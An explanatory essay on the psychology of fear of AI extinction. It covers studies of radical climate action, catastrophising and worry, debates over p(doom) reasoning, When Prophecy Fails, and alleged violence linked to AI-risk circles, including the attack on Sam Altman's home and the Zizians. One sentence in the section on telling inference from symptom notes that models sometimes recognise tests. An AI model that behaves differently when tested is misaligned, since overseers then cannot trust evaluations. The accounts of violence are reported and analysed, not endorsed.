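Hornsey, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, tested this with 1,427 Australians who said they supported action on climate change. They ran three surveys at six-month intervals, starting in June 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about conventional and radical action on scales from 1 to 7. Radical action covered breaking the law, violence, and supporting or funding organisations that do these things. For ethical reasons, the researchers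 asked about intentions rather than past crimes.

Very few people were interested in radical action. Almost half (45.9 per cent) strongly disagreed with all six statements, and only 56 people (3.9 per cent) scored above the midpoint, compared with 25.3 per cent for conventional action.

The table gives standardised coefficients from the three surveys combined. A coefficient of 0.30 means people one standard deviation higher on a factor scored 0.30 standard deviations higher on intentions, with the other factors held equal. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

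| Factor | Conventional action | Radical action |
|---|---|---|
| Collective victimhood | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Belief in human-caused climate change | −0.05* | −0.23 |
| Age | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Identification with others who share their view | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Favourable view of opponents | 0.05* | 0.12 |
| Empathy for opponents | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Moral conviction | 0.21 | 0.06 |
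| Anger | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Belief that the movement can succeed | 0.17 | 0.01* |
| Political conservatism | −0.10 | 0.03* |

The strongest predictor of both conventional and radical action was collective victimhood, the feeling that people who support climate action have suffered more than those who oppose it. Moral conviction and the belief that the movement can succeed predicted conventional action but hardly predicted radical action. People who believed more strongly in climate change tended to have weaker radical intentions. The 56 people who scored above the midpoint on radical intentions still tended to believe in climate change, averaging 5.50 out of 7 on belief, compared with 6.14 for everyone else. They were also about 12 years younger on average, at just under 40, and liked their opponents more.

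These findings are weaker than they appear. So few people were interested in radical action that a handful of careless answers could distort the results. People who click without reading will tend to seem less certain about climate change, friendlier to opponents and keener on lawbreaking than typical supporters, which is close to the profile Hornsey and colleagues found. The researchers removed anyone who failed either of two attention checks, but if even 30 careless people got through and scored above the midpoint, they would make up more than half of the 56 people interested in radical action. Only 42 per cent of the original group completed the third survey, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

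Intentions are also an uncertain guide to radical acts. Hornsey and colleagues cite a survey of psychology students in which anger and political despair were related to radical intentions, but not to the radical acts the students reported. Hornsey and colleagues also measured whether people believed in climate change, not how severe they thought it would be. Someone could be sure that humans are warming the planet and still expect the consequences to be manageable.

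The simple account fits committed activists better. A study of 203 current or potential members of Extinction Rebellion, a British group known for blocking roads, found that moral conviction, anger, identification with the group and belief in its effectiveness all predicted radical action. Perhaps strong concern brings people into a movement, and the group then has more influence on how far they go. The German finding about activist identity is consistent with this, as is a result from the Australians who answered all three surveys. When their intentions to take conventional action rose, their anger and moral conviction tended to rise afterwards, but not the reverse. People may become more convinced partly because they have decided to act.

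At least among the general public, concern about a danger predicts fairly well who will take ordinary action, but it does not fully explain why some people go further. Their age, their friends and whether they feel wronged also help explain it. When Reichstadter ended his hunger strike, he described a conspiracy against the human race, which expresses a sense of being wronged as well as of danger, though his case doesn't show what motivates other strikers.

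### What researchers know about AI

Some of the relevant research concerns extinction from any cause. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild.

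In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a similar question to 2,507 students and members of the public in Britain and the United States. The smaller catastrophe in their version killed 80 per cent of people. Most participants thought humanity should try to prevent extinction, but fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that the step from the smaller catastrophe to extinction was the worse one. The share rose to about 44 per cent when the question was about zebras, and to about three-quarters when participants imagined that survivors would go on to build an extremely good future. Most people seem to judge a catastrophe by the deaths it causes and don't think of the lost future unless something reminds them.

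Most people therefore do not feel the enormous stakes in philosophers' arguments about extinction. Someone who does count future generations will see the same event as far more severe, and may find other people's calm baffling. But the study measured only moral judgements, so it does not show whether such people also behave differently.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how an argument about AI changes people's beliefs. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard in March 2026 based on his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

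The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. Those who had heard little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

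The audience had chosen to attend a talk on extinction, and its starting estimate was ten times the 5 per cent median among AI researchers. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. There was no comparison group, and the audience may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The speaker, Soares, was also one of the paper's two authors.

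In Rogers's terms, the event raised people's sense of vulnerability. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether the audience thought anything could prevent the disaster, or whether anyone intended to do something about it. Health research suggests that those beliefs would affect what people did next at least as much as their p(doom).

No published study appears to have followed people over time to see whether a rising p(doom) leads them to protest, change jobs or stop saving. The closest evidence is the 2026 poll in which voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely than others to rank AI among their top issues, though people can rank an issue highly without acting on it. No one seems to have repeated Hornsey's survey with people who fear AI, so it is unknown whether those willing to break the law over AI estimate the danger as higher than those who only write to a politician.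 Stop AI and PauseAI could help answer that by letting researchers survey their members.

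## Why can a drastic response look like ordinary worry that has grown?

Psychologists describe worry as an attempt to solve a future problem by thinking about it. Unlike someone who can back away from a snarling dog, a person who fears losing their job next year may have nothing to do yet except think. Petrini and Arendt-Nielsen (2020), in *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing*, add that anxious people tend to believe that expecting the worst is useful because it prepares them for anything.

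Most people stop worrying once they have a plan or lose interest, but chronic worriers carry on because each answer leads them to another "what if" question. In the 1990s Michel Dugas and other psychologists in Quebec argued that intolerance of uncertainty keeps them worrying. People who have it find even a small chance of something bad hard to bear, so they keep looking for a certainty that thinking about the future can't give them. In an experiment the group published in 2000, people played roulette on a computer, and those the researchers had made less tolerant of uncertainty worried more. Extinction from AI suits this kind of worry because nobody can rule it out or say when it would happen, and few people can do much about it.

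Catastrophising is worrying through a chain of "what if" questions towards ever worse outcomes. In *The development and psychometric properties of a self-report Catastrophizing Questionnaire*, Pike, Serfaty and Robinson (2021) distinguish two mistakes that usually occur together: overestimating the chance of a disaster, and treating an ordinary setback, such as a social rejection, as if it were a disaster. They say that healthy people catastrophise too, and they regard it as a symptom only when it is part of a psychiatric condition. Extinction really would be a disaster, so nobody can make the second mistake about it, and whether someone is catastrophising about AI depends almost entirely on whether they overestimate the probability.

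### The catastrophising interview

The standard way to study how worry grows is an interview that Vasey and Borkovec (1992), in *A catastrophizing assessment of worrisome thoughts*, adapted from a therapy technique. The interviewer asks what worries the person about a topic, then what would be bad about that if it happened, and repeats the second question for each new answer until the person has no more. A student worried about an exam might describe failing it, then losing a university place, never finding decent work, and ending up alone. People also rate their discomfort as the chain grows and how likely they think its events are.

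Chronic worriers produced more steps than other people. The worriers felt worse as they went on, while the others' discomfort didn't change. With few exceptions, the two groups imagined the same kinds of events, but the worriers thought theirs were more likely to happen. Vasey and Borkovec suggest that worriers have asked themselves these questions so often that they have many answers ready.

Pike and colleagues point out three weaknesses in the method: the interviewer knows which people are the worriers, there is no objective standard for how catastrophic a step is, and asking for steps may lead people to supply more than they would have thought of alone. A bigger problem for judging beliefs about AI is that the interviewer doesn't check whether the answers are true. An engineer describing how a neglected dam might fail could also produce a long, grim chain, and every step might be right.

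Later studies suggest that the length of the chain depends more on the person than on the topic. Davey and Levy, in *Catastrophic worrying*, found that worriers built longer chains than other people even when they started from something good in their lives or from a worry the researchers had made up. Startup and Davey, in *Mood-as-input and catastrophic worrying*, found that putting people in a bad mood lengthened their chains, including on a task that called for positive steps.

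Their explanation is that people use their mood to decide whether they have finished. Someone who sets out to think of as many problems as possible and still feels bad takes the feeling as a sign that the job isn't done. But Davey, Eldridge and colleagues measured mood during the interview and found that the thinking itself makes worriers feel worse. Worriers therefore keep getting the sign to continue.

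### An argument made of steps

The argument for AI catastrophe also moves step by step to the worst outcome. A worrier could get from self-improving AI to extinction by asking one "what if" question after another.

However, people who disagree with this argument also use long chains of reasoning. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check the results for thirty speakers. A typical chain had five premises. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. Unless the optimists are nearly as worried as the pessimists, the number of steps is therefore a poor sign of worry. Koçak and colleagues suggest that the pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder.

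What matters more is how confidence changes as the chain grows. If a conclusion needs five independent steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 per cent

With ten such steps, the probability of disaster is about 11 per cent. Every extra step that has to go wrong should make a person less confident that the disaster will happen.

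People often judge a detailed story more likely than a simple one because it is easier to picture. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Forecasters who read about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break gave higher estimates than those who read only about a break, although an invasion and a break together can't be more likely than a break alone.

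Some people who worry about AI have publicly estimated the risk by multiplying the probabilities of each step in their argument. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones were true. The product is about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, but he didn't reach either figure by simply accepting a persuasive story.

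Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at 2 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has got through three stages is probably stronger than expected, so his estimated chance of getting through the fourth should go up. Anyone can also make a prediction look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

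The calculation also assumes only one route to the disaster. With two independent routes, each with a 33 per cent chance of leading there, the chance that at least one does is about 55 per cent. In an example from Koçak and colleagues, the sceptic's argument has the sturdier structure. Yann LeCun gave three parallel arguments that the risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used a single nested chain of reasoning to argue that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both were speaking in interviews, though, and might arrange their arguments differently on paper.

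### Inference or symptom

A drastic act may be the last step in a person's reasoning. Someone studies the argument, finds that experts who build the technology take it seriously, and concludes that there is a substantial chance of everyone dying. They then choose the act that seems most likely to help. They are probably frightened too, but so is anyone who runs out of a burning house, and running out isn't a symptom. On this reading, the behavior that needs explaining is that of people who believe the argument and stay calm. People in better spirits can also check the argument, and some of them have reached the same conclusion.

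The same act may instead be a way to end an unbearable feeling. On this reading, the person is distressed first and then settles on a danger large enough to explain the distress. A LessWrong writer called Valentine made this case from inside the community in a 2022 post, *Here's the exit*. He argued that people whose bodies are reacting as if they had minutes to live, when the danger is years away, aren't responding to the danger. Davey and Levy's results fit this, because people who imagine a chain of disasters following from something good in their lives could easily imagine one following from AI. A drastic act then brings relief, since the person is no longer helpless and no longer has to decide anything. The relief comes whether or not the act makes anyone safer, and it can lead the person to do something similar again.

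A drastic response can relieve worry and also serve a purpose. For example, the London PhD student who felt better after leaving machine learning may also have made a sensible choice.

Two findings complicate the idea that a drastic response is a symptom of distress. The first is that worry usually makes people cautious. In *Catastrophizing and Risk-Taking*, Pike, Alves Anet and colleagues (2023) had 263 people pump up a balloon on a screen, earning points with each pump but losing them if it burst. People who catastrophised more pumped slightly less (a correlation of −0.16), though only in the version with the smaller penalty. This accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation, and the task is very different from joining a blockade, but the result gives no reason to expect worriers to be unusually bold. The second is that anger did little to explain radical intentions in the Australian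 survey of climate supporters.

In *What's the Risk?*, Hengen and Alpers (2019) surveyed 630 people about spiders, snakes and everyday worries. More fearful people expected worse outcomes if they met the thing they feared, and bad outcomes in the other areas too, but they didn't think they were more likely to meet it. If fear of AI works in the same way, which nobody seems to have tested, it would affect a person's view of what a superintelligence would do more than their view of whether anyone will build one. The disputed part of the argument that AI will cause extinction is largely about what a superintelligence would do.

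### Telling them apart

One test is whether the person's estimate both rises and falls with the evidence. Suppose someone with a p(doom) of 50 per cent thinks a new model is equally likely to pass or fail a safety test. If a failure would raise their estimate to 60 per cent, a pass has to lower it to 40, because the two possible estimates must average to their current one. A person who would take a failure as proof of danger and a pass as proof that the model is hiding something isn't learning anything from the test. Models sometimes recognise tests, so a pass may justify only a small drop, but then a failure can justify a large rise only if failures are rare. Sceptics can make the same mistake if no result would raise their estimate.

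A drastic act should also fit a plausible plan, meaning that the person can explain who would do something differently because of it, and why. Trazzi could name one man and the promise he wanted from him. The person's answer doesn't settle whether they are anxious, because calm people often make bad plans and anxious people can invent a good reason afterwards. But someone who has no answer, or loses interest in the question of who it would influence, is probably getting something from the act other than its effect on other people.

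Davey, Startup and colleagues, in *The use of "as many as can" versus "feel like continuing" stop rules*, found that people who used the stop rule "as many as can" when worrying continued for longer in the catastrophising interview, while the rule "feel like continuing" had no connection with worry. Stop AI's advice to do "everything possible, short of violence" resembles "as many as can", because nobody finishes doing everything possible. The slogan doesn't measure anyone's mental state, but a person who lives by it will find it hard to know when to rest. Callender's limits are the opposite kind of rule, if Callender keeps to them.

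Finally, an observer can consider whether the person is still able to manage ordinary life. Clinicians use a similar test for generalised anxiety disorder. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires worry that is excessive, hard to control and present on most days for at least six months, and that causes serious distress or interferes with daily life. People who take drastic action disrupt their daily lives on purpose, so an observer has to look at the parts they didn't mean to give up. Someone who resigns on principle but still sleeps, eats and sees friends is in a different position from someone who resigns because they can no longer concentrate.

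Watching whether a person's estimate changes is probably the most informative of these tests, but it takes months and requires the person to be fairly honest. Strangers reading a news report can apply almost none of the tests. No one appears to have tried them on people who fear AI, so their error rate in this group is unknown.

### Distress and truth

Even if someone were clearly catastrophising about AI, that would not show that AI is safe. If a doctor tells a woman that she has a one in five chance of dying within a year, she will probably lie awake, but we can't tell from her insomnia whether the doctor read the scan correctly.

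Distress affects how much weight a person's warning deserves. Suppose a man is frightened of most things and would warn of an AI catastrophe whether or not the danger was real. An onlooker learns nothing from his warning, so it shouldn't change the onlooker's estimate of the danger. People who conclude that there is nothing to worry about because he is only anxious are treating his warning as evidence against the danger.

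Calm is no more reliable than alarm. A believer's alarm could come from worry, but a sceptic's confidence could just as easily come from what Witte calls fear control.

### What is known about distress over AI

Very little of the evidence concerns extinction. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, says that past clients and readers have begun to bring up AI as a source of anxiety. They ask her "Where do I fit now?" and what they can offer that AI can't. These people are distressed about their purpose and seem to expect to survive but feel useless. One clinician's impression also can't show how common the problem is.

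The surveys have a similar gap. Large majorities of Americans say they are concerned about AI, but concern is much milder than distress. The best-known questionnaire on "AI anxiety", by Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, covers learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, its misuse and humanoid machines. A survey about AI extinction modelled on the British one about climate anxiety would be easy to run, and it would show whether the people who are distressed are the same ones who take drastic action.

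In a December 2025 LessWrong post, Yudkowsky described how he stays sane while expecting the world to end. Among other things, he advised readers not to make the end of the world about themselves and to simply decide to be sane, though he doubted that he could teach this. Others in the AI safety movement recommend therapy or medication, but one person pointed out that therapists are more used to patients who despair about the climate than about AI.

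In one of these accounts, a person who had sometimes deliberately avoided thinking about AI risk reported feeling better during those periods, although their beliefs hadn't changed. If this person's experience is typical, distress depends on how much time people spend thinking about the danger as well as how likely they think it is. That would help explain how a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and sound relaxed. It would also mean that a frightened person can get help without first being persuaded that they are wrong.

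### Does sacrifice strengthen belief?

A person who has given up a career or fasted for weeks has a strong motive to keep believing the danger is real, as Mowshowitz said of people who spend their pensions. Some experiments support this. In 1959, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some women read embarrassing sexual words aloud to join a discussion group. All the women then listened to a very dull discussion, and those who had read the words rated it more highly than those who had got in easily.

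The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own behaviour. Thinking both "I suffered for this" and "this is worthless" is uncomfortable, so people revise the second thought. The theory's most famous example comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

*When Prophecy Fails* is about Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed extraterrestrials were sending her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and flying saucers would rescue her followers. Charles Laughead, a doctor and follower, lost his job for spreading her teachings. Festinger and colleagues joined the group undercover, along with paid observers. When no saucer came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had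 called off the flood. According to the book, the committed members then believed more firmly, and a group that had avoided publicity began ringing newspapers to win converts.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compared this account with Festinger's papers, some of them newly unsealed. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due. The book says that none of the fifty or more people who received Laughead's first announcement published it, but a magazine printed it that September. The book also interprets similar events differently depending on their date. It places the hour-plus Martin spent explaining her beliefs to a cemetery salesman in early December in a period of little recruitment, but treats the hour and a half she spent doing the same with an air force sergeant on 18 December as evidence of how hard the group was working.

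The researchers also helped cause what they reported. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and thought he had a special spiritual rank. On the night the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was losing his faith and begged for help. Laughead replied that he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the cancelled flood.

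Laughead gave his speech to comfort a man he took for a spiritual authority, at the man's request. It may have been sincere, but the circumstances are a reason to be cautious about the common view that it perfectly describes how sacrifice traps a believer.

Kelly also found that the belief didn't last. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and the group broke up. Her followers later published twenty-four volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Studies of other groups whose predictions failed, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses, mostly found that the failure weakened the groups or made them recruit less.

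Kelly makes a strong case about the recruiting and the researchers' conduct, but a less complete one about belief. He found no record that Charles Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after the prophecy failed. They kept their worldview even though they gave up the date. A reader in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of Kelly's article, added that Festinger's team behaved just as their own theory predicts, responding to contrary evidence by spreading the theory more energetically.

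The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on *When Prophecy Fails* alone, but a large study has also failed to confirm one of its predictions. The theory predicts that people who feel they chose to write an essay in favour of a policy they dislike will change their minds more than people who feel they had to. In 2024 a team from 39 laboratories reported a test with nearly 5,000 students, some of whom wrote such essays, and didn't find this difference. The study tested the effect of choice, not sacrifice, so Aronson and Mills's result may still hold. It is reasonable to suspect that a hunger strike makes the striker more certain, but the evidence is weaker than the fame of *When Prophecy Fails* suggests.

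### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Critics have long compared fear of AI with religious prophecies of the end. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed to a small group with special knowledge, an all-powerful being about to arrive, and a demand that followers devote their lives to preparing for it. He argued that people can reasonably dismiss AI alarm without refuting it, just as they can turn away strangers in robes without refuting their theology. The comparison also applies to AI enthusiasts. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci found the themes of Jewish and Christian apocalypse mostly in writers who looked forward to leaving their bodies and living for ever in machines.

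Cegłowski's rule works well for deciding what to spend an evening on, but less well for deciding what is true, because a resemblance between two groups of people isn't evidence about computers. Supporters of the AI safety movement reply that their claims come from arguments about a technology that exists, and that outsiders can examine each step. The podcast study gives them some support, since Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mainly over causes and forecasts, and hardly at all over values. Evidence can change a forecast, whereas nobody could check Martin's messages. But some of the most important steps, such as whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers, are hard to test before one exists, so believers are asking others to accept those steps partly on trust.

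Critics also point out that every prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. This is a fair reason for caution, but a weaker one than it sounds, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. Most of the failed predictions came from scripture or visions. People who study volcanoes or epidemics have a much better record, and the dispute is partly about which group AI researchers belong to.

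How people behave when a predicted date passes may be the best way to find out. Unlike a prophecy of a particular day, a forecast that gives a probability isn't disproved by a year without catastrophe, but it should still change. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next ten years, spread evenly, should put the chance for the remaining five at 33 per cent if the first five pass safely, unless other news has raised it. If all ten pass safely and they announce a 50 per cent chance for the following decade, they should be able to say what they have learned since the first forecast.

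## Why have a few people turned to violence?

Almost nobody who fears extinction from AI has hurt anyone. Since 2022, however, a few people with some connection to the AI safety movement, or to the communities it grew out of, have been accused of serious violence. Some of these cases had much more to do with AI than others.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco, starting a small fire on a gate. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had told them he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt at either place.

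California prosecutors accused Moreno-Gama of attempted arson and of attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry a possible sentence of 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors separately accused him of trying to destroy property with explosives and of possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Newsday, 2026).

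In *Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Villalobos (2026) describes a three-part document that police found on the suspect. One part is titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". Another says its author had killed or tried to kill Altman, and lists the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. The author writes that if he urges others to commit crimes, he must "lead by example" and show that he is "fully sincere".

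If Moreno-Gama wrote this, he saw the attack partly as a way to prove his commitment through sacrifice, though the people killed would have been others. A criminal complaint also gives only the prosecution's account, since its purpose is to show grounds for an arrest.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had a history of autism and mental illness and was in "an acute mental health crisis". She called the case "a property crime at best". His parents, in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), describe him as a loving person who had never been arrested, and say they had been trying to get him effective treatment. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that the evidence showed an intent to murder. The FBI called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be true, because people with severe mental illness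 can still make plans.

In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*), but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

The court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of going to trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing this for now. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) gives 19 August as the date of the preliminary hearing, where a judge decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No news organisation appears to have reported a conviction since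 then.

### His contact with campaign groups

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role in the group, took part in no campaigns and attended no events. None of his messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they thought was ambiguous.

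His tone hardened, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and called the development of AI "a race to the grave". In December 2025 he wrote on PauseAI's server that it was "time to actually act", which could mean anything from writing to a senator to murder.

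Several months before the attack, he also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. According to the group's account, reported by Goldman, someone told him firmly that it would, and he then stopped posting. Neither group seems to have influenced him much, though he could have read far more than he wrote.

### Two shootings in April 2026

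Two days after the attack, police arrested a man and a woman over possible gunshots near Altman's home. The charge was negligent discharge, or firing a gun carelessly. OpenAI told Fox News that the incident was unrelated to Altman and that nothing suggested anyone was targeting his home. Nobody has established an AI-related motive, so the incident shouldn't be counted as an attack over AI.

A few days before the firebombing, somebody fired shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a planned data centre. Gibson said he found a note under his doormat reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) notes that police had given no details of a suspect or motive. It also cites Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, which had recorded at least six cases in a year of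 local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. Opposition to data centres is mostly about their local effects, so these cases provide little evidence about fear of extinction.

### The break between Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

Stop AI's co-founder Sam Kirchner is the clearest case of a committed campaigner who reportedly gave up on nonviolence. In November 2025, he allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, in an internal dispute. Hall recalled him saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Members called the police, worried about what he might do, but the call had no result. The group removed him.

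Kirchner then missed a court hearing over an earlier arrest for blocking the doors of an OpenAI office. Members went to his flat, found it unlocked and empty, and contacted the police again. On 21 November OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after callers told police that he had threatened to go to its offices and "murder people". An internal alert said he might have tried to get weapons, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

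No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026, and in July the Israeli news site ynet still called his disappearance a mystery. The threat remains an allegation, and he has given no public account of what happened.

Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* describes the activist as frustrated that Stop AI's efforts were too slow and did not go far enough. The group was already breaking the law by blocking doors, so he had apparently lost faith in civil disobedience as well as lawful protest.

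### The Zizians

The group that journalists call the Zizians is linked to more deaths than any other case here, but is less closely connected with AI. The name comes from "Ziz", the online name of Jack LaSota, a blogger who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s hoping to help prevent an AI catastrophe. LaSota joined the rationalist community, a network of people who try to reason more accurately, many of whom worry about AI. Evan Ratliff's account in *Wired* (2025) describes how LaSota came to believe that the community's leading organisations were corrupt. In November 2019, police arrested LaSota and three others who had protested in robes and masks outside a reunion held by one of these organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality.

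LaSota's followers were strict vegans who considered killing animals an atrocity. LaSota taught that the two halves of a person's brain could be separate people, one good and the other not. Former associates and journalists have described members depriving themselves of sleep to try to bring the halves out. Some members also cut off contact with their families.

The authorities have linked six deaths to people in this circle.

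| When and where | Who died | What the authorities allege |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member of the circle | Tenants attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, who shot two of them in self-defence |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of Michelle Zajko, another member | Somebody shot them at home; prosecutors had charged nobody with it by late 2025 |
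| January 2025, California | Lind, who was due to testify about the 2022 attack | Maximilian Snyder murdered him to stop him testifying |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut murdered Maland during a traffic stop; Bauckholt died in the same exchange of gunfire |

Youngblut pleaded not guilty, and Michelle Zajko has publicly denied killing her parents. Police in Maryland arrested LaSota in February 2025 on trespassing and weapons charges. As of late 2025, LaSota faced no charges over any of the deaths.

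Fear of AI helps to explain how some of the people involved met, but it doesn't explain who died. None of the dead was targeted for working on AI. Lind had been in a dispute with his tenants over unpaid rent, and Maland was doing his job.

Rationalist ideas about threats may also have contributed to the violence. Some rationalists argue that a person with a firm policy of never giving in to threats will receive fewer of them. LaSota took this to an extreme, holding that people should resist almost regardless of the consequences. Someone who lived by that rule could turn a quarrel with a landlord into a fight to the death. This is a plausible reading of LaSota's writing, but nobody has shown that these ideas caused any of the killings.

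### Radical opinions and radical actions

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that opinions and actions need separate explanations. In a 2017 paper they described two pyramids, each with the most people at the bottom.

| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | People who feel a personal moral duty to use violence | Terrorists, who attack civilians |
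| Third | People who think violence for the cause is justified | Radicals, who break the law for it |
| Second | People who sympathise with the cause but not with violence | Activists, who act legally |
| Bottom | People who don't care about the cause | People who do nothing for it |

McCauley and Moskalenko describe radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids, rejecting an older model in which people's opinions grow more extreme until they act. People can skip levels, and someone at the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that about 99 per cent of people with radical opinions never take radical action. Some people join a violent group without strong opinions, because they love somebody in it or want status or revenge, and may adopt the group's beliefs later.

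Believing that AI will kill everyone does not by itself put a person above the second level of the opinion pyramid, because a person can believe this without thinking violence is justified. PauseAI's members are mostly at the second level of both pyramids, while Stop AI's blockaders have reached the third level of the action pyramid but not of the opinion pyramid.

Unsurprisingly, few people move from opinion to violence. An attacker risks prison and the loss of family and friends, and most people find it very hard to hurt a stranger. Even someone who thinks an attack would be justified can leave it to somebody else. Most people also spend their time with others who would talk them out of it.

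The September 2026 poll suggests that about 40 million American adults think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity. Ten attackers would be about one in four million of them. Anyone who explains the violence by belief alone therefore has to account for why nearly all believers are peaceful.

### Comparing the explanations

People have put forward at least five explanations for these cases, and none fits all of them equally well.

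| Explanation | Moreno-Gama (accused) | Kirchner (alleged threat) | The Zizians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction rhetoric | Fits the writings attributed to him | Fits | Fits the group's origin, not the choice of victims |
| Mental illness | Diagnosis mentioned in court; defence says psychosis | A colleague blamed anxiety; no known diagnosis | Unclear |
| Isolation | Little contact with either campaign group | Lost his place in the group he founded | Some members cut off their families |
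| Small closed group | None established | Stop AI was small but public | Fits best |
| Loss of faith in lawful routes | Possible | Fits best | Partly: the break with institutions came first |

The evidence on mental illness is strongest for people who act alone. In 2015 Emily Corner and Paul Gill compared 119 lone attackers with terrorists who belonged to groups. About 32 per cent of the lone attackers had a history of mental illness, against about 3 per cent of the group members. Still, about two-thirds of the lone attackers had no known history of mental illness, and hardly anyone with a mental illness attacks a stranger.

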